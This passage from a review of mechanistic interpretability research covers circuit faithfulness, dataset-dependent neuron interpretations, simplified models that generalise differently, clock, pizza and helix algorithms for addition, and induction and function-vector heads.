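The way researchers score a circuit can hide whether the explanation is complete. Suppose a head sends information to twenty later components, but the proposed circuit includes only two of those connections. Source-level scoring keeps all twenty because the head belongs to the circuit, while edge-level scoring keeps only the two.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used both methods to score the connections common to all five conditions. Measured accuracy was higher with source-level scoring, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. In the largest model, these connections looked almost complete with source-level scoring but could barely do the task with the other method.

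Wang and colleagues kept or removed whole heads, so their 87% faithfulness score has a similar limit. It is evidence that the heads in the circuit are sufficient in that setting, but not that information travels between them along the proposed connections.

### What the frequency study could have missed

The method may have found no separate mechanisms here because it cannot detect them. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, separate interventions confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs.

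The same procedure correctly distinguished the two mechanisms in all six cases. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 (1 means identical), compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, but it might miss a subtler division in a pretrained model.

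In the copying study, circuits kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own words. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that this advantage comes from how they replaced activations, because it vanished when they used zeros instead. Their explanation is convincing for the 160-million-parameter model, which could still do some of the task with zeros. In the three larger models, using zeros reduced accuracy to near chance, leaving almost no advantage to measure. Using means left gaps of about 5 to 7 points in those models, though none was statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialised.

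Depending on the model, an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test also treated each connection as the same at every position in the text and did not examine features inside components. Two mechanisms that used the same connections at different positions could therefore have looked like one.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits for different word-frequency bands transferred well, scoring 94–99%, although rare words no longer produced consistently larger circuits. In one of the five models, circuits scored 1.9 points higher on their own band, a statistically significant difference.

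Frequency did have one clear effect in the copying task. The models reached their answer later for rare words (about 78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%). So the same circuit can process different inputs at different speeds, and the researchers don't yet know why. They conclude that differences between circuits don't by themselves establish different mechanisms. The data support that conclusion better than they support the stronger claim in the paper's title.

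### When a neuron's meaning depends on the dataset

Even when there is only one candidate explanation, it may hold only for the data that suggested it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an example, a neuron in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated this neuron most were about the meaning of songs. A researcher looking only at this data might have labelled it a song neuron.

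Among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to those that described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each set had an obvious pattern, but the patterns were unrelated.

This neuron was not unusual. Two people looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, without knowing which sets were controls. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets. Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

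They also looked at random directions in BERT's activations, and both found patterns in 27 of 33 cases, compared with only 4 of 29 for sentences drawn at random. A random direction could therefore look as meaningful as a neuron, even though there was no reason to think BERT used it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to come from the same small neighbourhood and share a topic. Different datasets occupy different regions, so a new dataset puts a different neighbourhood at the far end. Human labelling errors may also have contributed. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, and they don't rule out that some directions keep the same meaning across all of them.

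*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem should be smaller for neurons that promote a particular next word, because their function is less likely to change with context. The study drew its examples from The Pile, a large and varied text dataset, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two parts of the dataset. This is a sensible precaution, but the paper acknowledges that researchers could still misinterpret a neuron if its highest activation occurred only in one kind of text.

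### Simplified models that fail outside their data

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. They hope the simplified version works the same way as the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether it does, using two-layer transformers trained to match brackets. Given a sequence such as "( [ ]", the model has to predict that the next closing bracket is ")".

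Researchers simplified the part of a model's second attention layer that determines which earlier bracket the model attends to, reducing its representations to four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified version made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave a different answer. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original model generalised.

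Another simplification gave the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the bracket it ranked highest, instead of spreading its attention across several. The simplified model matched the original closely, except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75% of those right, and the simplified model did slightly better. The explanation that the layer attends to the most recent unmatched bracket was almost right, but it left out a weakness of the original model.

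They found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger where the next character depended on one precise feature of the context, and smaller where several nearby clues pointed to the same answer. This is a problem for mechanistic work because researchers most want to explain the precise, rule-like cases.

This can happen when a feature is essential to the task but accounts for little of the variation in the activations, as in a small experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). The network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, it still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better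 than chance on the hard feature.

### The indirect-object circuit on new prompts

The indirect-object circuit is a good test of these concerns because many researchers have re-examined it. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score compares averages over many prompts, which can hide errors on individual ones. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 6 on one and 1 on the other. Both average 3.5, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

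*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. For the indirect-object circuit, these included sentences in which one person gives another a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. In the published explanation, none of the circuit's seven groups of heads depends on what is given, so the explanation provides no reason to expect romantic objects to matter. Overall, the circuit failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a significant fraction of inputs.

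The same study found a similar problem in a circuit for completing Python documentation. If the prompts that supplied the replacement activations included a parameter named "file", the circuit could predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain that word. The failure therefore depended on the replacement text as well as the prompt being tested.

When Wang and colleagues altered sentences to repeat both names, the model made more errors, as expected from the circuit. But they wrote that they did not fully understand the mechanisms at work in those sentences. Correctly predicting the full model's behavior is not evidence that the same heads play the same roles on the new prompts.

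More recent work suggests those roles may vary even within the original task. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into families that reflected how the prompts were written. A name mover head could keep its general role across these families while carrying quite different internal signals.

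In the token-frequency study, different connections seemed to do the same job, while in Franco and colleagues' study, the same heads did the same general job using different signals. Both results make it risky to infer a mechanism from a list of components. But Franco and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts and did not test whether a circuit from one family would work on another, so it is unclear how different the mechanisms are.

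### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One answer is that an explanation only needs to be useful. If it lets researchers predict and control what a network will do, it may not matter to them whether another explanation would work as well. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute about dormant pathways partly in these terms. Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that their method still allowed prediction and manipulation.

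This view has some support in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion differently but give identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Anderson took a similar attitude to whether the mind represents information as pictures or propositions.

The other answer is that an explanation with incompatible rivals has not been established. Someone who says that a network computes XOR by "A and not B" is making a claim about what happens inside it. If an incompatible account passes all the same tests, they give no reason to prefer that claim. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want a unique explanation, such as requiring it to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also point to a proposal from cognitive neuroscience to combine several kinds of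 test, and they acknowledge that a unique explanation may sometimes be unattainable.

The practical view is reasonable when all the surviving explanations lead to the same predictions in the cases that matter. The comparison with physics is weaker when researchers have tested only a narrow range of inputs, because rival explanations of a network may lead to different predictions on other inputs. For example, the simplified bracket models were useful on familiar patterns but misleading on new ones.

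Some practical goals also require researchers to know about rival explanations. Suppose a developer wants to remove a dangerous ability by disabling the circuit responsible for it. If a second circuit can do the same thing, the ability may survive. GPT-2 small, for example, largely kept its ability to name the indirect object when Wang and colleagues removed its main name mover heads. The developer needs to know whether the circuit they found is the only one, even if they do not care which explanation is true.

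## Do large models add numbers the way toy networks do?

Addition is a good test of whether explanations of toy networks transfer to large models, because researchers have studied it closely in both small networks and language models. The toy version is usually modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic 100 + 50 is 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It memorised those early on and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

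### Adding on a clock face

The network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding them gives 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It has to combine the stored values, and two trigonometric identities show how:

> cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
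>
> sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The stored cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 300°, and 0 and 1 for 90°. The angle-addition identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°.

The network then scores every possible answer c. If w is the angle for one unit, the score is

> score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. But on the ordinary clock face the neighbouring answers, 12 and 2, score 0.87, so the right answer wins narrowly. The network widens the gap by using several clocks that turn at different speeds. This is what happens to 10 + 3 with a second clock that moves 150° per hour:

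| Candidate answer | Clock at 30° per hour | Clock at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the next-highest answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five clocks. For each unit, they move 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn.

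A Fourier transform revealed these clocks in the weights. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the vectors for the input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that turn neuron activations into output scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at the same five frequencies.

The activations fitted too, with the cosine or sine of the sum explaining 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along the directions that the output weights use. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change.

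They also removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger, but removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. The other frequencies were therefore slightly harmful noise, perhaps left over from memorising.

Few mechanistic explanations have this much support. *Case Studies*, an online review that grades published claims about mechanisms, puts this explanation in its top category, but only for the toy network. Nanda and colleagues point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network that solves one task with one circuit.

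### Clocks and pizzas

Even on this task, a small change in design can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the clock algorithm. The other network, whose fixed attention gave every position the same weight, also arranged the numbers in circles but combined them differently, using what the researchers named the "Pizza" algorithm.

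The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the answer. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

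Finding the line requires absolute values, which simple neurons can compute easily. The clock algorithm requires multiplying one input by the other, which is easier with attention. The pizza algorithm also has a weakness. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. This shows up in the scores:

> Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))
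>
> Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Several circles can make up for this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close on another. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

For single circles in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who tested only the clock formula could have taken the 75% figure as decent support for the wrong algorithm.

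As Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The researchers left most of the non-circular algorithms unexplained. So even in toy networks, the best-understood algorithm for modular addition is not the usual one, and it seems to become less common as the networks get deeper.

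*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm covers the variants. This is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues found. Clocks and pizzas both place numbers on several circles and add up the resulting scores, so a general enough description fits both. But that description has to leave out how the network combines its two inputs, and predicting when the network's confidence will be low requires that detail.

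### Do different networks learn the same algorithm?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the universality hypothesis on small networks trained on related tasks. Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle.

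They proposed that networks represent each operation as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and combine operations by multiplying the matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, then

> score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. It is largest when c⁻¹ undoes the combination of a and b, which means c is the right answer. The clock algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

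Chughtai and colleagues trained two types of network on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. However, a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and the 50 networks that learned the five-card shuffles from different random starting points varied in which sets they used and how many. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they learn the same features and circuits.

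Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. On their account, most of the neurons detect simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether card 5 ends up in first place, and the neurons don't multiply matrices.

Card 5 ends up first if the first shuffle moves it to the place from which the second shuffle takes its first card. A neuron can test for this by giving every place a number, then adding the number of the place used by one shuffle and subtracting the number of the place used by the other. If the places match, the result is zero. Twenty-five facts of this kind are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

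The neurons in these networks turn negative values into zero, so under this account a neuron can miss a mismatch that gives a negative result. Replacing that rule with the absolute value should therefore help, even though the network never trained with it. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. When Stander and colleagues made the change in 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average error fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion.

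They argue that most of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices fits their account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest. For instance, the scores that Chughtai and colleagues matched to traces would look much the same if the network were counting shared facts about card positions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues have since proposed another circuit and used mathematical proofs to check their understanding (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024).

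The dispute weakens the case for weak universality, because the claim that all the networks share an algorithm depends on identifying that algorithm correctly. It does less to weaken the evidence that networks vary with their random starting point, since Stander and colleagues also saw details change from run to run.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see two algorithms where there is one. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies equally, unlike networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of the analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating, so 6 is 3³ and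 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying 6 by 4 therefore means adding the exponents to get 3⁷. Since the powers repeat every six steps, 3⁷ equals 3¹, or 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7.

The earlier analysis had looked for waves across the numbers in their usual order. When the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents instead, they found that a one-layer transformer that multiplied modulo 113 used a few clear frequencies, much like the clocks for addition.

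### A helix in three language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether such models use the clock algorithm anyway. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J, the activations for numbers contained waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 units, along with a component that rises roughly in a straight line. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100 and modelled each number a as a combination of nine terms:

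> a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, so this structure is called a generalised helix. The period-10 wave tracks the last digit, the period-2 wave distinguishes odd from even, and the straight line tracks size.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on one sum but replaced the activation for the first number with the one from another sum. They then measured how much the score for the other sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, the real activation raised the score by 8.34 and the nine-term helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A nine-term polynomial raised it only 37% as much as the real activation did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no relevant effect, so the result wasn't just due to having nine adjustable terms. This is good evidence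 that GPT-J uses periodic representations when it adds.

The evidence for the algorithm itself is less complete. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into the answer. Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of its 28 MLPs achieved 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with formulas based on the helices preserved roughly 75% of the model's performance with the real values.

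Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, and they say that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this computation in the toy network either. The gap matters more in a language model, because the clock and pizza algorithms differ in exactly this step. A match of about 75% doesn't settle which algorithm the model uses, because the clock formula also fitted a pizza network well, although the percentages for the two fits measure different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

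### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B, and described their findings very differently. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, each of these neurons slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely output.

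The researchers used patching to find a circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With the rest of the model set to its average activations, the circuit in Llama 3 8B had a faithfulness of 0.96. They tested only problems the model had answered correctly, so the figure doesn't cover its mistakes. They then narrowed the later MLPs down to 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, which were enough for high faithfulness. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

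To check the labels, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still got most of the affected problems right, as one would expect if several heuristics support each answer. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from irrelevant heuristics.

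The heuristics also help to explain errors. On average, the heuristic neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong than on those it got right. A shortage of heuristics was not the cause, because the problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average.

These tests show that the neurons matter in the cases their labels describe, but they are weaker evidence that the rules are independent of one another. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

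### Why the two descriptions differ

Both studies analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Both found that a few attention heads move the numbers to the end of the prompt, that MLPs do most of the calculation, and that a small fraction of the neurons is enough for this.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each neuron, while Nikankin and colleagues classified its output. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(36° × (s − 5)), where s is the sum. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for every other digit. If the neuron becomes active only when its input is above 0.9, it responds only to sums that end in 5. It would then be correct to describe the neuron's input as a wave with a period of 10 and its output as a heuristic for the last digit.

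The studies also covered different tasks. The helix account is mainly about addition. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the helix had less effect than the nine directions along which the activations vary most. Nikankin and colleagues found that, across four operations, about 45% of the neurons important for each one were not important for the others. A collection of rules describes all four operations more naturally than a single clock would.

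The two accounts still differ factually. On the clock account, the model builds one representation of the sum and later neurons read the answer from it, whereas on the heuristics account, many neurons contribute separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark's strongest evidence for a shared representation is that a helix for a + b with only nine terms could stand in for much of the activation at the equals sign. At some layers, it worked better than the 27 directions along which that activation varies most.

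But many separate rules could together produce that helix, since they all add their outputs to the same residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues describe Fourier features as part of a larger mechanism, with some heuristics relying on them. The two accounts may therefore describe the same computation at different levels. To find out, researchers will need to isolate the step that combines the numbers.

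Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku has elements of both. The path that finds the last digit of 36 + 59 does what a wave with a period of 10 could do, and the path that estimates the total resembles the heuristics for ranges of results. An estimate anywhere from 86 to 104 would be enough, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The model therefore doesn't have to carry a 1, although it gave that explanation when asked. The account comes from tracing selected prompts, so it has no percentage to compare with those for the other models.

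### What carried over from the toy networks

The clearest similarity between the language models and the toy networks is that both represent numbers with waves, but the waves differ. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies such as 14 and 35 steps in 113, which have no special meaning, while the periods in GPT-J match the decimal system. Researchers learned from the toy result what kind of structure to look for, but they could not have used it to predict which periods they would find.

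Circles alone are also not enough for ordinary addition. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide evenly into 100, so 30 and 130 occupy the same point on every circle. A language model that adds 60 and 70 therefore needs other information to get 130 rather than 30. The straight-line part of the helix could supply it, as could an estimate of size like the one in Haiku. A toy network trained only on modular addition needs neither, because it doesn't have to distinguish numbers that differ by a multiple of the modulus.

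How a model splits text into tokens also limits the comparison. Both studies used only numbers that are a single token in each model. Gemma 2 9B has a separate token for every digit, so it must combine the 3 and the 6 before it can use a helix for 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to need additional algorithms, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for such models. For these models, the toy network that adds five-digit numbers one digit at a time may be a better guide than the clock.

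*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links a model's ability to handle the same problem in different formats to whether it uses the same circuits for them. Modular addition networks can't show whether circuits are shared across formats, because they receive numbers in only one format.

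## Do induction heads explain how large models learn from context?

Language models can learn a new task from the prompt while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model may continue with "Cairo", although the prompt doesn't mention capitals. An influential explanation of in-context learning came from studies of toy transformers, and researchers have since tested it on models with billions of parameters.

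### A copying circuit in two layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a two-layer model they found heads that work together to repeat earlier text. Take the sequence "red 7 blue 4 red", with each word or digit as one token:

| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds |
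|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | Nothing useful |
| 2 | 7 | "follows red" |
| 3 | blue | "follows 7" |
| 4 | 4 | "follows blue" |
| 5 | red | "follows 4" |

The first-layer head, a previous token head, marks each position with the token before it. At position 5, a second-layer head, called the induction head, attends to an earlier position marked "follows red". That is position 2, and the head copies the token there, which raises the score of 7 as the next token. If the head had matched "red" itself, it would have attended to position 1 and copied another "red".

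The circuit performs two copying steps in sequence, so it needs two layers. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models learned cruder rules about which tokens tend to follow which others.

Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation of induction heads on random tokens repeated several times, where a model can't rely on the usual patterns of language. The heads still attended to the right tokens. Their weights also supported the explanation, because they made the heads match identical tokens and raise the score of whichever token they attended to. This is strong evidence about a two-layer network, but the researchers warned that they were still far from reverse engineering large models.

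### The case for models of every size

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They included heads that match and copy similar items as well as identical ones. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning as

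> score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so the score measures how much predictions improve with more text. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In models with two or more layers, the score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

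Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments and graded each one. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing when the heads can form also shifts in-context learning | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
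| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| The same heads can do more abstract tasks | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| The circuit's workings suggest that it should help | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Small and large models develop in similar ways | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

The second argument comes from an experiment that changed the architecture so that a head could match against a mix of each earlier token and the token before it. This let a single layer form induction heads, which normally takes two. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This suggests that the ability to form induction heads is enough to produce the improvement, but a large model might have other ways to produce it.

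The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. The paper has no such results for its full-scale models. For those, it relies mainly on evidence that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, based on only about 15 snapshots of each model during training. The paper also suggests another explanation for this timing. Models might first learn to combine heads across layers during that period, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

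The argument from abstract tasks rests on a few examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head matched words between English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens. The examples show that an induction head can do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

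The score is also a problem because it rewards a model for predicting "Dursley" better once a story has used the name several times, which is different from learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues recognised this distinction and chose the score because it was more general. They found it strange that a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had almost the same score. The larger model predicted better at every position but gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

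Later researchers often treated induction heads as the main explanation for few-shot learning, or learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. That claim is much stronger than the claims that large models have induction heads, that the heads copy, or that they form when later tokens become easier to predict.

### Induction heads do exist in larger models

The claim that induction heads exist has held up well. Researchers usually test for them with a prefix-matching score, which they get by repeating a sequence of random tokens and measuring how much attention a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025)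 found broadly similar induction scores across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

A high score shows what a head does on random tokens, but not whether it uses the toy model's circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. They could not reverse engineer induction heads in any model with MLPs. So the heads' behaviour carried over to larger models more clearly than their mechanism did.

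The evidence that models need induction heads for copying is more mixed in small models. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three of the eight models, but the effect was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have compensated. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage, so the head is only part of the explanation.

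### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Removing many heads at once gives clearer results. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two kinds of copying head. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token induction head copies one piece at a time. A concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store the whole word's meaning, and copies that meaning.

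To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues patched each head's output at the position just before a multi-token word and checked whether the word's second token became more likely. A head that helps predict the second token before the model has reached the first probably carries the whole word. The top concept heads overlapped little with the top token-copying heads.

They then gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list, such as the same words in another language. In Llama 2 7B, removing heads had these effects:

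| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Still works | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

Each removal damaged a task that the other removal left intact, so the difference can't be due to one task being harder. Models could still copy English words after either removal because they can do so with either kind of head. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

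Removing 32 token heads made the models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama 3 8B, for example, replaced a Python loop with a list comprehension, a more compact way to write the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot".

These results support the claim that token induction heads copy tokens. In these models, the heads are vital for exact copying, but translating a word depends more on other heads.

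### Heads that carry the task

To translate a list of words, a model has to work out that the task is translation. Todd and colleagues identified a possible mechanism for this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts that demonstrated the same task. Adding the resulting function vector to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model do the task without examples. For instance, a vector for antonyms can make the model give opposites even though the prompt never asks for them.

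To find the heads responsible, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts:

> function vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

Todd and colleagues found that some high-scoring heads in GPT-J were also induction heads. Others attended to the example answers in the same way but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

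Function vector heads also differ from concept heads. They seem to carry the task, while concept heads seem to carry the content. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads on a prompt translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function vector heads between translation prompts, the output language changed but the word's meaning did not.

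Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and another 19 to measure the effect of removing heads. Each prompt contained ten examples. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with an average.

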